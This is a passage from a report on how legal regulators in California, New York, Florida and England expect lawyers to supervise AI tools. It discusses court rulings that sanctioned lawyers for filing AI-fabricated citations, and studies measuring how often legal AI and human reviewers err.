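The State Bar's guidance is stricter than the ABA's contract example about how much output a lawyer must review. It describes lawyers as responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". A lawyer who read only a test sample of her contract summaries would struggle to claim that she had reviewed all the outputs. The guidance also ties review and verification to the learning and skill reasonably necessary for the matter, which seems to leave room for judgement. She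 could defend sampling on that basis, but the wording about "all outputs" is plainer and counts against it.

The rule amendments have changed during drafting. According to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), COPRAC approved a first version in March that added language to six existing rules instead of creating a separate rule for AI. A comment to the competence rule, quoted by Xira, said that a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. Read literally, this would have ruled out relying on a tested subset, as the ABA allows, and would have covered even trivial uses, such as an AI-drafted email to schedule a client meeting.

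COPRAC revised the proposals after public comment. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second version requires a lawyer to exercise professional judgement about all aspects of using AI, including inputs and outputs. The express duty to verify now applies to legal authorities. She must confirm that they exist and that she has cited them accurately, whether she is writing to a court, a client or another party. That duty would not cover the 4,000 summaries, so she would have to use her own judgement about how to check them.

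The proposed amendments to the supervision rules still concern people. Managers would have to make reasonable efforts to establish policies on AI, and lawyers would have to instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants in using it. The State Bar of California left both proposals unchanged after the first round of comments. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* observed that the term "agentic AI" appeared nowhere in the draft, although the court had raised the subject. COPRAC addressed agents in the guidance instead.

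The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page listed a further round of comment on the AI amendments, open until 12 January 2027. The State Bar described the changes to every rule as changes to the official comments, although LawNext presented the amendments as a move from non-binding guidance towards formal obligations. Under California's Rule 1.0, comments help lawyers interpret the rules but are not themselves a basis for discipline. A lawyer could still face discipline under the rule that a comment explains, so the amendments would matter, but less than a new rule would.

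The state legislature took a more direct approach in Senate Bill 574, which it passed on 31 August 2026 and which needed the governor's signature to become law. The bill would require attorneys to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI outputs and correct errors before using them. Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* describes a stricter provision for court papers, which would settle who checks citations and how many. The attorney responsible for submitting a filing would have to verify every citation in it personally and could not rely on an associate's word. The bill would also require attorneys to disclose their use of generative AI in all documents they submit to a court.

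The same state has therefore produced three different standards for work that never reaches a court. The guidance calls for review of all outputs, the second draft of the comment calls for professional judgement and a check of cited authorities, and the bill would require reasonable steps. The standards overlap, and a careful lawyer could try to satisfy all three, but she still couldn't learn from them how many lease summaries to read.

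### New York and Florida

New York has a rule for court papers that is separate from its broader guidance. Part 161, which the courts adopted effective 1 June 2026, lets lawyers prepare submissions with AI without disclosing it, whereas California's Senate Bill 574 would require disclosure. New York lawyers must still "carefully review the paper", according to the New York Unified Court System's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026).

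The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's House of Delegates approved on 31 October, covers practice more generally. One guideline covers the supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and "automated systems" together, and another covers agents and other systems authorised to act. This arrangement suggests that the association regards overseeing software as a supervision matter in its own right. The operative text is short. The guidelines on supervising lawyers, the duties of subordinates, automated systems and agents all begin on the same page, and about 12 pages of commentary on supervision come later. The association is voluntary, so its guidelines do not bind the state's lawyers as the court rule does.

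*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reported on 3 December that a Florida Bar ethics committee was to vote the following week on a proposed advisory opinion on AI agents, with a final vote likely in the spring. Under the proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement, and lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording a conversation.

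The Florida draft also shows why lawyers need to do more than check an agent's finished text. In its example, a lawyer asks a system to manage her calendar. The system could then assign other agents to read her email, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and draft agendas. By the time she looks at the agenda, an agent may already have recorded a confidential conversation. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) raises the same concern and argues that lawyers must control what an agent may do as well as check what it writes. Florida's list of prohibited tasks gives them some limits to set. But much of what agents do falls between managing a calendar and negotiating a claim, and for those tasks a lawyer still has to decide which steps need her approval.

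### How the documents answer the six questions

The table compares how the most detailed of these documents address the six supervision questions. It covers only their AI-specific guidance and leaves out the general duties of supervision, which still apply.

| Question | ABA Opinion 512 | SRA guidance and SRA notice | State Bar of California guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises? | Managers set policy and supervisors oversee the people using AI; nobody specific oversees the tool | An authorised individual keeps ultimate responsibility; the reviewer must be human | The lawyer supervises "technological agents"; managers set policy and arrange training |
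| With what competence? | A reasonable understanding of the particular tool's abilities and limits | No AI-specific standard for the reviewer | An understanding of the system's data sources, limits and common failures, and of how far it can act alone |
| Under what instructions? | A clear policy on permitted uses | Safeguards before anyone enters client information | A policy, limits on access, and a ban on agents filing documents or contacting courts autonomously |
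| With what monitoring and escalation? | Lawyers keep up with changes in the tools; no triggers for escalation | Systems to manage AI risks; no triggers for escalation | Periodic reassessment and monitoring of agents' access; no triggers for escalation |
| With how much review? | It depends on tool and task, and a tested subset may be enough; elsewhere, all outputs | "Appropriate" review, and a check of every authority cited to a court | All outputs, with a lawyer's approval for every filing |
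| With what record and power to stop the work? | No log of outputs or checks; nobody named to withdraw the tool | Solicitors must be able to justify decisions; no AI log and nobody named to withdraw the tool | Approval before filing; no log of checks and nobody named to withdraw the tool |

All three bodies address competence or instructions, but none requires a record showing that someone checked a particular output. If a client complains, a supervisor could produce the firm's AI policy and training certificates but still have no evidence that anyone compared the client's lease with the AI summary of it.

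California's guidance is the most complete on AI agents and the clearest about what a system must never do alone. It is no better than the others on escalation. It requires lawyers to keep control of strategic decisions but doesn't specify which warning signs should make a system stop and get a lawyer's input. For a tool that answers clients' questions overnight, those signs may matter more than a general policy.

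### Why the answers are missing

This is partly because regulators wrote the existing rules for people. Interpreters can extend them to AI by analogy, as the ABA did with its checks on providers, or find another basis, as COPRAC did with competence, but deriving a new requirement from them is harder. Rule 5.3 does not mention a log of prompts, so an ethics committee that demanded one would be making a rule, which is not its job.

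The SRA has a further reason not to fix the share of summaries that a partner must read. It regulates by outcomes, which means that it sets the standard firms must meet and deliberately leaves them to decide how to meet it in their own circumstances. A firm may use whatever AI tools and working methods it likes, provided that its work stays competent and its supervision effective.

The tools also change faster than the guidance. The State Bar of California replaced its 2023 guidance after about two and a half years, largely because AI agents had arrived. Florida is preparing a second opinion less than three years after its first. The New York State Bar Association recommended in its guidelines that it approve periodic updates to them. If a regulator had set a sample size in 2024 using the error rates of that year's models, lawyers would now be following a number based on products many of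 them no longer use.

Differences between firms make precise rules even harder to write. A firm with 800 lawyers could easily meet a requirement that a second lawyer check every AI draft, but a sole practitioner could not. The large firm could comply with a rule that the sole practitioner could meet and still run a chatbot across 30 offices with no central oversight. The State Bar of California says that a lawyer's obligations depend on the client, the matter, the practice area, the size of the firm and the tool, which might be a free chatbot or a custom-built system.

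These reasons explain the absence of a fixed sample size, which would have to vary with the tool and the work, but not why no document names a person with the power to withdraw a faulty tool. Firms of every size could name someone, though a sole practitioner would have to name herself, and that choice would not become outdated when a new model was released.

### Whether open standards are a virtue

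Regulators can give good reasons for leaving the standards open. The SRA argues that its approach gives firms freedom to adopt new ways of working. NY Daily Record (2024) reported that New York City's ethics committee, in its 2024 opinion on generative AI, took the view that in developing areas "lawyers need guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions" that could stymie progress. COPRAC similarly added to existing rules instead of writing a new one. LawNext interpreted this as a belief that AI sharpens old duties more than it creates new ones.

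Open standards are also harder to evade. If the rule were to check 5% of summaries, some firms would check only the easiest 5%. A firm with a duty to supervise effectively would find it harder to defend itself if the other 95% were full of mistakes. The first California draft's duty to verify every output is clear, but it requires the same effort for a meeting invitation as for advice on a merger. Lawyers who find the rule unreasonable for minor tasks may start ignoring it when the work is important.

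Critics reply that practitioners cannot tell how much oversight is enough. Katten commented that Opinion 512 "may raise as many questions as it answers". FRB Law's *When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up* called New York City's guardrails helpful "but not really at the same time". Its example is that the city's committee told lawyers not to put confidential information into open AI systems, but did not say whether deal terms, company valuations or even the parties' names count. A lawyer needs to know that before using AI to draft an agreement. The firm wanted a positive duty to investigate AI products before buying them.

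Keckley's report shows that opinion within the New York City Bar Association varies. Two years after one committee warned against hard-and-fast rules, a committee of the same association called for a national framework in the Model Rules. The two positions are compatible, since a framework can consist of broad principles, but the later paper suggests that some in the association no longer found local guidance sufficient. Lawyers who work in several states would benefit from not having to compare a Florida opinion, a New York court rule and three California standards.

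Uncertainty also harms clients. A cautious lawyer may read every summary and bill for the time, which removes most of the benefit of using the tool. A less cautious lawyer may decide that a quick look is "appropriate" and learn only after a client has lost money that her regulator disagrees. The current English wording does not clearly rule out either approach in advance.

The regulators are right not to fix an amount of review, because no single percentage would suit both old supply agreements and the leases on which a purchase depends. But the critics are right about much of the rest. A requirement to name the person responsible for a tool, keep some record of checks and be able to withdraw the tool could apply to any model or type of work. A sole practitioner could meet it with a note on the file. It would add some administration, and a firm could still fill in the record without doing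 the checks, so a general duty to supervise effectively would still be needed.

Regulators could also give more guidance on how much to review without fixing a number. The SRA already does this for the supervision of people. Its guidance contains six case studies, including one in which the sample is too small for high-risk work, but none involves AI. A case study about a firm using AI to summarise leases could state how many leases it summarised, how it chose its sample, what errors it found and whether the regulator thought it had done enough. Firms with different work could adapt the reasoning, and the SRA could replace the example when the technology changed. The ABA's contract example is a start, but it gives no figures, so a lawyer cannot compare her own test with it.

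Until regulators publish such examples, lawyers will have to learn what counts as inadequate oversight mainly from disciplinary decisions and court rulings. The recent AI rulings cited in the SRA's notice mostly concern false or inaccurate authorities put before a court, so lawyers can learn a good deal from them about unchecked citations but very little about other failures, such as not reading a lease.

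## Whom courts hold responsible when AI errors are filed

Judges have been ruling on AI-invented cases since 2023. An appendix to the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes an early American example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York lawyer filed research from ChatGPT. Neither his opponent nor the court could find seven of the cases it cited. When the court ordered him to produce them, he asked ChatGPT to summarise them and submitted the summaries. The judge imposed financial penalties on two lawyers and their firm.

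In later cases, several people often handled the document before it was filed, and judges have had to decide which of them should have caught the error.

### *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*

In June 2025 the High Court decided two cases together under its Hamid jurisdiction, the power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to the court. In the first, a man challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed his claim to be in priority need. A law centre represented him, and a pupil (trainee) barrister wrote and signed the grounds. She cited five cases that did not exist, one under a reference number that belongs to a ruling on a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had a duty to house him during the review, although the statute only gives it a power to do so.

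The law centre's chief executive, a solicitor, supervised the paralegal who dealt with the barrister. When the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases, the paralegal repeatedly asked the barrister for copies. The barrister eventually drafted a reply that treated the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". The chief executive approved it, asking only that "I" and "me" be changed to "we".

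The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court then considered each person separately and found the paralegal blameless because she had reported every problem to her superiors and followed their instructions. The first judge could not have known this, since the reply went out in her name and the notes and internal emails that cleared her were still confidential. Without those records, she might have been blamed for a reply that two lawyers had written and approved.

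The court referred the solicitor to the SRA. It wanted the regulator to consider, among other things, his inadequate response to the council's letters and whether he had satisfied himself that such a junior barrister was competent for the work. The centre had never checked barristers' citations, and he has since told his staff to check all of them.

Nobody has established that AI produced the fake citations in the leading English case on AI errors. The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she later suggested that she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In the court's view, she had either knowingly cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and both would be contempt of court. The court chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because those proceedings could not resolve questions about the people who had trained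 and supervised her. She said that nobody had checked her written work, which her chambers disputed. The court referred her to the Bar Standards Board and asked it to examine her supervision too.

In the second case, *Al-Haroun*, a client suing two banking companies for £89.4 million did the legal research himself, using public AI tools among other sources. His solicitor repeated the citations in his own witness statement without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of the fake cases bore the name of the judge hearing the application. The High Court found it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research, and it referred the solicitor to the SRA. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the papers and advised against the application, partly because he had not put the papers before the court.

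Under the judgment's general rule, which is wider than either case, lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using it for professional work such as advising clients. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The High Court doubted that telling the tool not to answer when unsure would make a material difference, though an earlier tribunal had suggested that this could reduce the danger.

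The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners, who might never see the document, to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that lawyers understand their duties when using AI. It warned that judges in future Hamid hearings would ask whether they had done so, and that publishing more guidance would not be enough by itself.

### *Munir* and the missing records

Five months after that warning, the Upper Tribunal decided two immigration cases together in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which it issued in November 2025 despite the citation year. In the first case, *UK*, an adviser working alone had cited a Court of Appeal case called Horleston. He first denied "unequivocally" that he had used a language model, and later guessed that he had clicked on Google's AI mode by accident. When the judges tried AI mode themselves, rewording the same question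 produced several different panels that had supposedly decided Horleston, all made up of judges who were sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time. The tribunal would have referred the adviser to his regulator, but he had already reported himself.

The second case concerned Fiza Munir, a Pakistani student whom the Home Office had refused permission to stay in the UK after her course. In June 2025 her solicitors applied for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and filed 20 single-spaced pages of grounds. One solicitor's name appeared beside the statement of truth on the claim form, but nobody had signed the grounds.

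The judge who read the papers listed four authorities that he could not find as cited. One had the name of a case he had decided, but the grounds gave the wrong court and attributed to him a conclusion that was not part of his reasoning. He ordered the firm's compliance officer, who was the solicitor named on the form, to identify the author.

The solicitor replied that a "part-time trainee lawyer" had written the grounds under his supervision, relying on an outdated template, practitioners' blogs and personal notes. He said he had missed his usual checks because he was caring for his mother after a stroke. At the hearing he described the author as a "very junior caseworker" and, when the judges pressed him, revealed that the caseworker was his brother. He said his brother had a law diploma from 15 or 20 years earlier and had practised in Pakistan, and he accepted that his brother had relied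 on false citations generated by AI.

The judges could not understand why the solicitor had given his brother this work, or why he had not checked it before filing. *Mazur* has since confirmed that unlicensed staff may do litigation tasks under an authorised person's supervision, but there was little sign of supervision here. According to the medical evidence, the mother was in hospital in August, two months after the filing. The solicitor said that his staff could not use AI at the firm. The judges pointed out that anyone with access to Google has access to AI, and concluded that he had done nothing to warn his staff about it.

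He said that another colleague had completed the claim form and signed it in his name, but he did not know which colleague. He told the judges that a spreadsheet would show who had worked on the case, and they paused the hearing so that he could fetch it. The spreadsheet did not list Ms Munir's case. He first said that the firm deleted cases six months after closing them, then that it might be four months, and finally that it had deleted this one in March 2025, which was three months before it filed the claim.

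When asked how many other cases his brother had worked on, he suggested two, three or four, but said "Nothing is for sure." He had also deleted the template he blamed for the errors and could not clearly say what kind of document it was. The judges thought it very likely that the brother had worked on other clients' files, possibly with more false citations, and nobody could now identify those files. Even a basic list of who drafted what would have let the firm check them.

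The Upper Tribunal concluded that the case was "principally about supervision" and the duty not to mislead the tribunal. The qualified lawyer in charge must ensure that someone checks the document and that only accurate documents go to the tribunal, so it made no difference whether a "hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had inserted the errors. The judges accepted that the solicitor regretted what had happened and had an unblemished 15-year record, but they still referred him to the SRA for the false citations and for failing to supervise his brother in this case and an unknown number of others.

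The tribunal added that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work. Both fail the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help a junior lawyer develop. That reason applies only when there is a junior to train, so a solicitor who pastes ChatGPT's research into his own grounds belongs to the less culpable group, although he may have taken no more care than the supervisor. Thinking of the chatbot as a junior therefore does not put a lawyer in the more culpable group.

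The decision also announced a change to the claim form for judicial review in the Upper Tribunal. The lawyer must now confirm, in a signed statement of truth, that every authority cited:

- exists;
- can be found using the citation given; and
- supports the proposition of law for which the lawyer cites it.

The tribunal plans similar changes to other forms. Lawyers who sign the statement in a case with false authorities should ordinarily expect a referral to their regulator. Only the third confirmation requires reading the judgment, and none of the three covers a relevant case that the AI left out. Solicitors already have a separate duty to tell the court about relevant cases they know of, but a lawyer who relied on the AI may not know about the missing case.

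The new wording would not by itself have fixed the problem at Ms Munir's solicitors, where someone else signed the form in the supervisor's name. The wording works only if the person who signs has checked the authorities or knows who did.

### When the supervisor brings in the error

American judges have dealt with more complicated cases. A 2025 order from the US District Court for the Central District of California, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, concerned a policyholder represented by two firms. A lawyer at the first firm used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to the second firm without mentioning AI. Lawyers at the second firm used the outline to write the brief without asking where the research came from, and nobody at either firm appears to have checked the research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

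The brief went to a special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the dispute. He could not find two of the authorities it cited and emailed the lawyers about them. They sent a new version the same day without those two, but it still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. An associate thanked him for catching mistakes the lawyers had "inadvertently included".

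The special master thought this second filing was perhaps the worst part of the affair. He struck out the briefs, refused the client the documents she sought, and ordered the two firms to pay a total of $31,100. He called the episode a "collective debacle" but sanctioned no individual lawyer, since they had all admitted their mistakes and apologised. The client did not have to pay any of this money, but she lost the motion through no fault of her own.

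In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a supervisor introduced the errors. A large firm was defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's claim. A less senior lawyer drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, a partner and the deputy head of the practice group, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The drafter corrected typing errors, signed the motions and filed them. He said he did not normally check citations that came from his supervisors.

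The head of the group let his name go on both motions. He did not read the first. He skimmed the second and approved it within about 15 minutes, assuming his deputy had already reviewed it. His team expected whoever added an authority to check it, so once the partner skipped that check, nobody else would do it. The prisoner's lawyers found five false or mistaken citations.

The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing authorities. She also made them send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. The drafter and the group head had not known that AI was used, but she found their indifference to whether the motions were true tantamount to bad faith. She thought the modest fines other courts had been imposing were not deterring anyone.

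The usual supervision, in which senior lawyers check juniors' work, would have missed these errors because the senior lawyer was the one using AI. The firm told the judge it needed to make clear that juniors must verify any filing they sign, even when a senior lawyer sends it to them. That may be awkward for an associate whose career depends on the partner. Requiring someone to check every citation in the final version, no matter who added it, would at least spare her from singling out the partner's work.

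### Signatories, supervisors and firms

| Case | Who used AI | Who signed or filed | Who supervised | Outcome, and for what failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* | Unproven; the barrister denied it | The barrister signed the grounds | A solicitor oversaw the paralegal; chambers oversaw the barrister's training | Costs against the barrister and law centre; referral of the barrister over the false cases and her explanations, and of the solicitor over his response and his choice of barrister |
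| *Al-Haroun* | The client | The solicitor, in his own witness statement | No supervisor at issue | Referral of the solicitor for using unchecked research |
| *UK* | Probably the adviser, by accident | The adviser | Nobody | No referral needed after he reported himself |
| *Munir* | The solicitor's brother, a junior caseworker | An unidentified colleague, in the solicitor's name | The solicitor | Referral of the solicitor for false citations and failed supervision |
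| *Lacey* | A lawyer at the first firm | Lawyers at the second firm | No single supervisor at issue | $31,100 from the two firms for unchecked research and a misleading correction |
| *Johnson* | A supervising partner | The lawyer who drafted the motions | The partner and the group head | Reprimand, removal and referral of all three for failing to check; no sanction for the firm |

Courts agree most clearly that the person who signs a filing must make sure that the authorities it cites exist and support the argument, and that not knowing AI was used is no excuse. The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama cited two other rulings from 2025 in support. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a court fined lawyers who had let a colleague use their signatures on motions they never saw. In *Versant Funding v. Teras*, a court held a local lawyer liable for filing a document that an out-of-state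 colleague had prepared with AI.

However, courts do not always sanction a lawyer whose name is on the document. The Alabama judge released two lawyers whose names appeared on the motions. One had only received copies of the drafts by email, and the other's name had been included by mistake.

Lawyers have also argued that the fake cases did no harm because the legal points they were cited for were correct. Judges rejected this argument in both American orders and in *Ayinde* and *Munir*. The Alabama judge called it "a stroke of pure luck" that real cases supported the same points, and did not want to encourage lawyers to skip the research when they already feel sure of their conclusions.

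The rulings are less clear on how far a signatory can rely on a colleague's check. The Upper Tribunal expected the solicitor to ensure that someone checked the grounds, which suggests that he could have delegated the task. The Alabama judge similarly criticised the group head for neither verifying the motions nor asking anyone else to. But *Wadsworth* describes the duty to ensure that existing law supports a filing as nondelegable. These positions may be compatible if a lawyer can delegate the check but still answers for the result. None of the rulings explains what a signatory should ask her colleague before signing, or whether she needs a written note of what the colleague checked.

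Judges also differ on how much to blame supervisors. The Upper Tribunal would usually consider the supervisor more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work. In *Ayinde*, the barrister came close to contempt proceedings while the court ruled them out for the solicitor, and in Alabama the drafter, partner and group head all received the same sanctions. The differences partly reflect what each person did afterwards. The barrister gave explanations that judges did not believe, and the Alabama group head asked to be excused from the hearing within hours of learning about it.

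The two main American orders seem to conflict on whether to hold firms responsible. In *Lacey* only the firms had to pay, with no individual penalized. The judge in *Johnson* sanctioned the individual lawyers but released their firm. She credited the firm with warning its lawyers in June 2023, requiring a group leader's written permission to use language models for research, and setting up an AI committee. After the errors came to light, the firm also hired another firm to review 330 filings. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations and found no other fabrications.

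The outcome in *Johnson* may not mean that a policy will protect a firm in other cases. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers most court papers, a firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions like those in *Johnson*, so the judge relied on the court's inherent powers and looked for bad faith, which she did not find in the firm. With a motion that Rule 11 covers, she would have started from joint responsibility. The measures she listed from before the incident also included no check on whether lawyers were following the policy. The group head said that nobody had ever asked him for permission to use ChatGPT, which could have prompted him to ask his team what they were using.

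### Counting the cases

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The list also includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. A party can be a person without a lawyer, so the total is not a count of lawyers' mistakes. The vendor Vaquill reported that the list had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

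The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, or about three new entries a day, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). From then until October 2026 the average was about five a day. Some of the increase could be due to better detection. eDiscovery Today doubts this, asking why better detection has not also turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But a judge who overlooked a fake citation in 2023 would not have written about it, so there would be no ruling to find now.

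The SRA's figure is much smaller. It counts the 42 reports the SRA received in the year to July 2026, which are unproven allegations about the people and firms it regulates. Judges have referred cases to the SRA, and some solicitors have reported themselves. A case like *Munir* could appear in both figures, but the SRA can also receive reports about work that never reached a court.

Neither count gives an error rate. Calculating one would require the total number of documents lawyers prepared with AI, including the accurate ones, and nobody has to report those.

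### Errors that no judge sees

Fabricated citations dominate the rulings partly because they are easy to look up and opponents have good reason to check, since a fake case can discredit the other side's argument. The council's solicitor found the fake citations in *Ayinde*, the prisoner's lawyers found them in *Johnson*, and the person deciding the matter found them in *Lacey* and *Munir*.

Even these errors can get past a judge. In the Upper Tribunal's *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025), a barrister used ChatGPT to draft grounds of appeal and cited a non-existent case called Y (China). A lower tribunal let the appeal proceed, partly on the point the case supposedly supported. When a later panel challenged him, he asked ChatGPT over lunch, and it produced text that described the case as real. The tribunal referred him to the Bar Standards Board. In *Lacey*,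 the special master admitted that the brief had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him until he looked up the cases, and that he had nearly included the false material in an order.

Subtler errors are more likely to go unnoticed, but opponents sometimes catch them. The council's solicitor in *Ayinde* also spotted the misstatement of the housing statute, though he knew that law well and was already suspicious. Charlotin notes that the full range of false citations is "necessarily wider" than his list, and false citations are only one kind of mistake.

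Most legal work has no opponent checking it. Clients who receive a letter of advice usually hired a lawyer because they could not judge the law themselves. A client who does discover an error, such as a break clause missing from a lease summary, might complain or settle a negligence claim privately, and then no judge would write about it. The absence of such cases from the list is therefore weak evidence that AI summaries are accurate.

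Firms that learn only from court rulings may focus too much of their effort on court filings. After *Johnson*, the firm promised to review every authority in any document going to court. The law centre in *Ayinde* told its staff to check barristers' citations. Both responses are sensible, but neither would catch an inaccurate contract summary or an AI-drafted clause that leaves the client exposed to risk.

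The High Court's rule covers some of this work, because it requires lawyers to check AI research before using it to advise clients. A lawyer who relies on a case in a letter of advice has to look it up, just as she would for a court filing. The rule is harder to apply to the 4,000 lease summaries, because checking each one against its authoritative source means reading the lease itself. None of these decisions addresses whether she could read a sample instead, or how she would know that the person checking the sample was likely to notice a missing clause.

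## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers have barely measured how likely lawyers are to notice mistakes in AI output, such as a missing clause. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) divides the risk of relying on a tool into how often it fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. Williams, who works for New York's appellate courts, says studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail at single points in time, but not how serious the failures are or how often reviewers notice them. Court rules and ethics opinions nevertheless treat careful human review as sufficient protection.

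### How often the tools are wrong

*Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that research tools built for lawyers gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of difficult queries. This is the best-known error rate, but the results were already circulating in 2024, so they describe earlier versions of these tools.

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, collected answers to 200 research questions in July 2025 for a newer test, *VLAIR* (2025). US law firms supplied the questions and model answers, and lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Practising lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI had a combined score of 69% for accuracy,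 sources and presentation, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products.

The markers could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that exactly one answer in five was wrong. It still leaves many errors for a reviewer to find, especially in harder work. Scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers' lower score is poor evidence of how well they can review, because nobody asked them to check the AI's work. They also tended to write shorter answers, which lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer.

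The test may also make the industry look better than it is. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders appeared in it. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that vendors could withdraw before publication, and that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. Thomson Reuters has since begun publishing its own evaluations. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one in which experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. The company was evaluating its own product, and Alexander is its vice president for CoCounsel's reliability.

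Fabricated citations are easier to count than wrong answers. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 prompts for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 case citations in the results. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name. The fabrication rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model and the newest they tested.

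All eight models had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so the rates may not apply to a product that searches a legal database before answering. The rates also exclude real cases cited for something they did not decide. Newer models also gave reviewers more work because they cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which a lawyer will have to look up instead of recognising from memory.

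### Trials with law students

These tests leave out the human reviewer. Randomised trials include one, though usually a student, and they measure the finished work instead of the tool's raw output.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized controlled trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students who used GPT-4 worked much faster than those without it, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

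Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tools and got better results (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026). They compared students using o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, with students using Vincent AI, which draws on a legal database, and students using no AI. In the first version of the trial, 127 students worked on six assignments (LawSites, *Another New Study of Legal AI*, 2025). Both tools improved overall quality on four assignments and cut the time taken on five, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI.

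The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, so better writing was not a reliable sign of more accurate legal work.

The finished assignments contained 11 instances of invented material in the work done with o1-preview and three in the work done with Vincent AI, about as many as in the work done without AI. If each group produced about a third of the assignments, fewer than one in 20 of those written with o1-preview contained an invention. These counts don't show what share of the inventions the students caught. The students using o1-preview could have deleted a hundred fake cases, or the model could have produced only a dozen and the students missed nearly all of them.

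A later trial at the University of Minnesota came closer to testing review itself. About 100 law students took part, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes the stages:

1. The students had up to 75 minutes to turn five sources into a summary of a legal rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
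2. They answered six multiple-choice questions without the sources or AI.
3. They had up to an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. They all used Gemini to revise the resulting memo in 20 minutes.

Students who used AI in the first stage produced summaries that were 50% to 70% better. They also wrote better memos in the third stage, when nobody had AI. The researchers had expected early use of AI to weaken students' understanding, but it didn't over one sitting. A supervisor who learns a subject with AI's help may therefore still be able to judge work on it, though the trial could not show how years of relying on AI would affect her judgement.

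In the final stage, when students revised their memos with AI, weak memos often improved but some strong ones got worse. Students had to decide which suggestions were better than their own text, and some of the best students apparently accepted ones that were not. Part of the decline might have happened without AI, because students who score unusually well the first time tend to do a little worse the second time. No group revised its memos without AI for comparison. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are mentally tired or working to an artificially tight deadline, but many lawyers check filings under both conditions.

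All these trials used students, who know less law than a partner but may have had more time and fewer distractions. The students were also working on their own assignments, whereas a partner reviewing an associate's draft is less familiar with the sources and may not know which parts came from AI.

### Accepting the machine's answer

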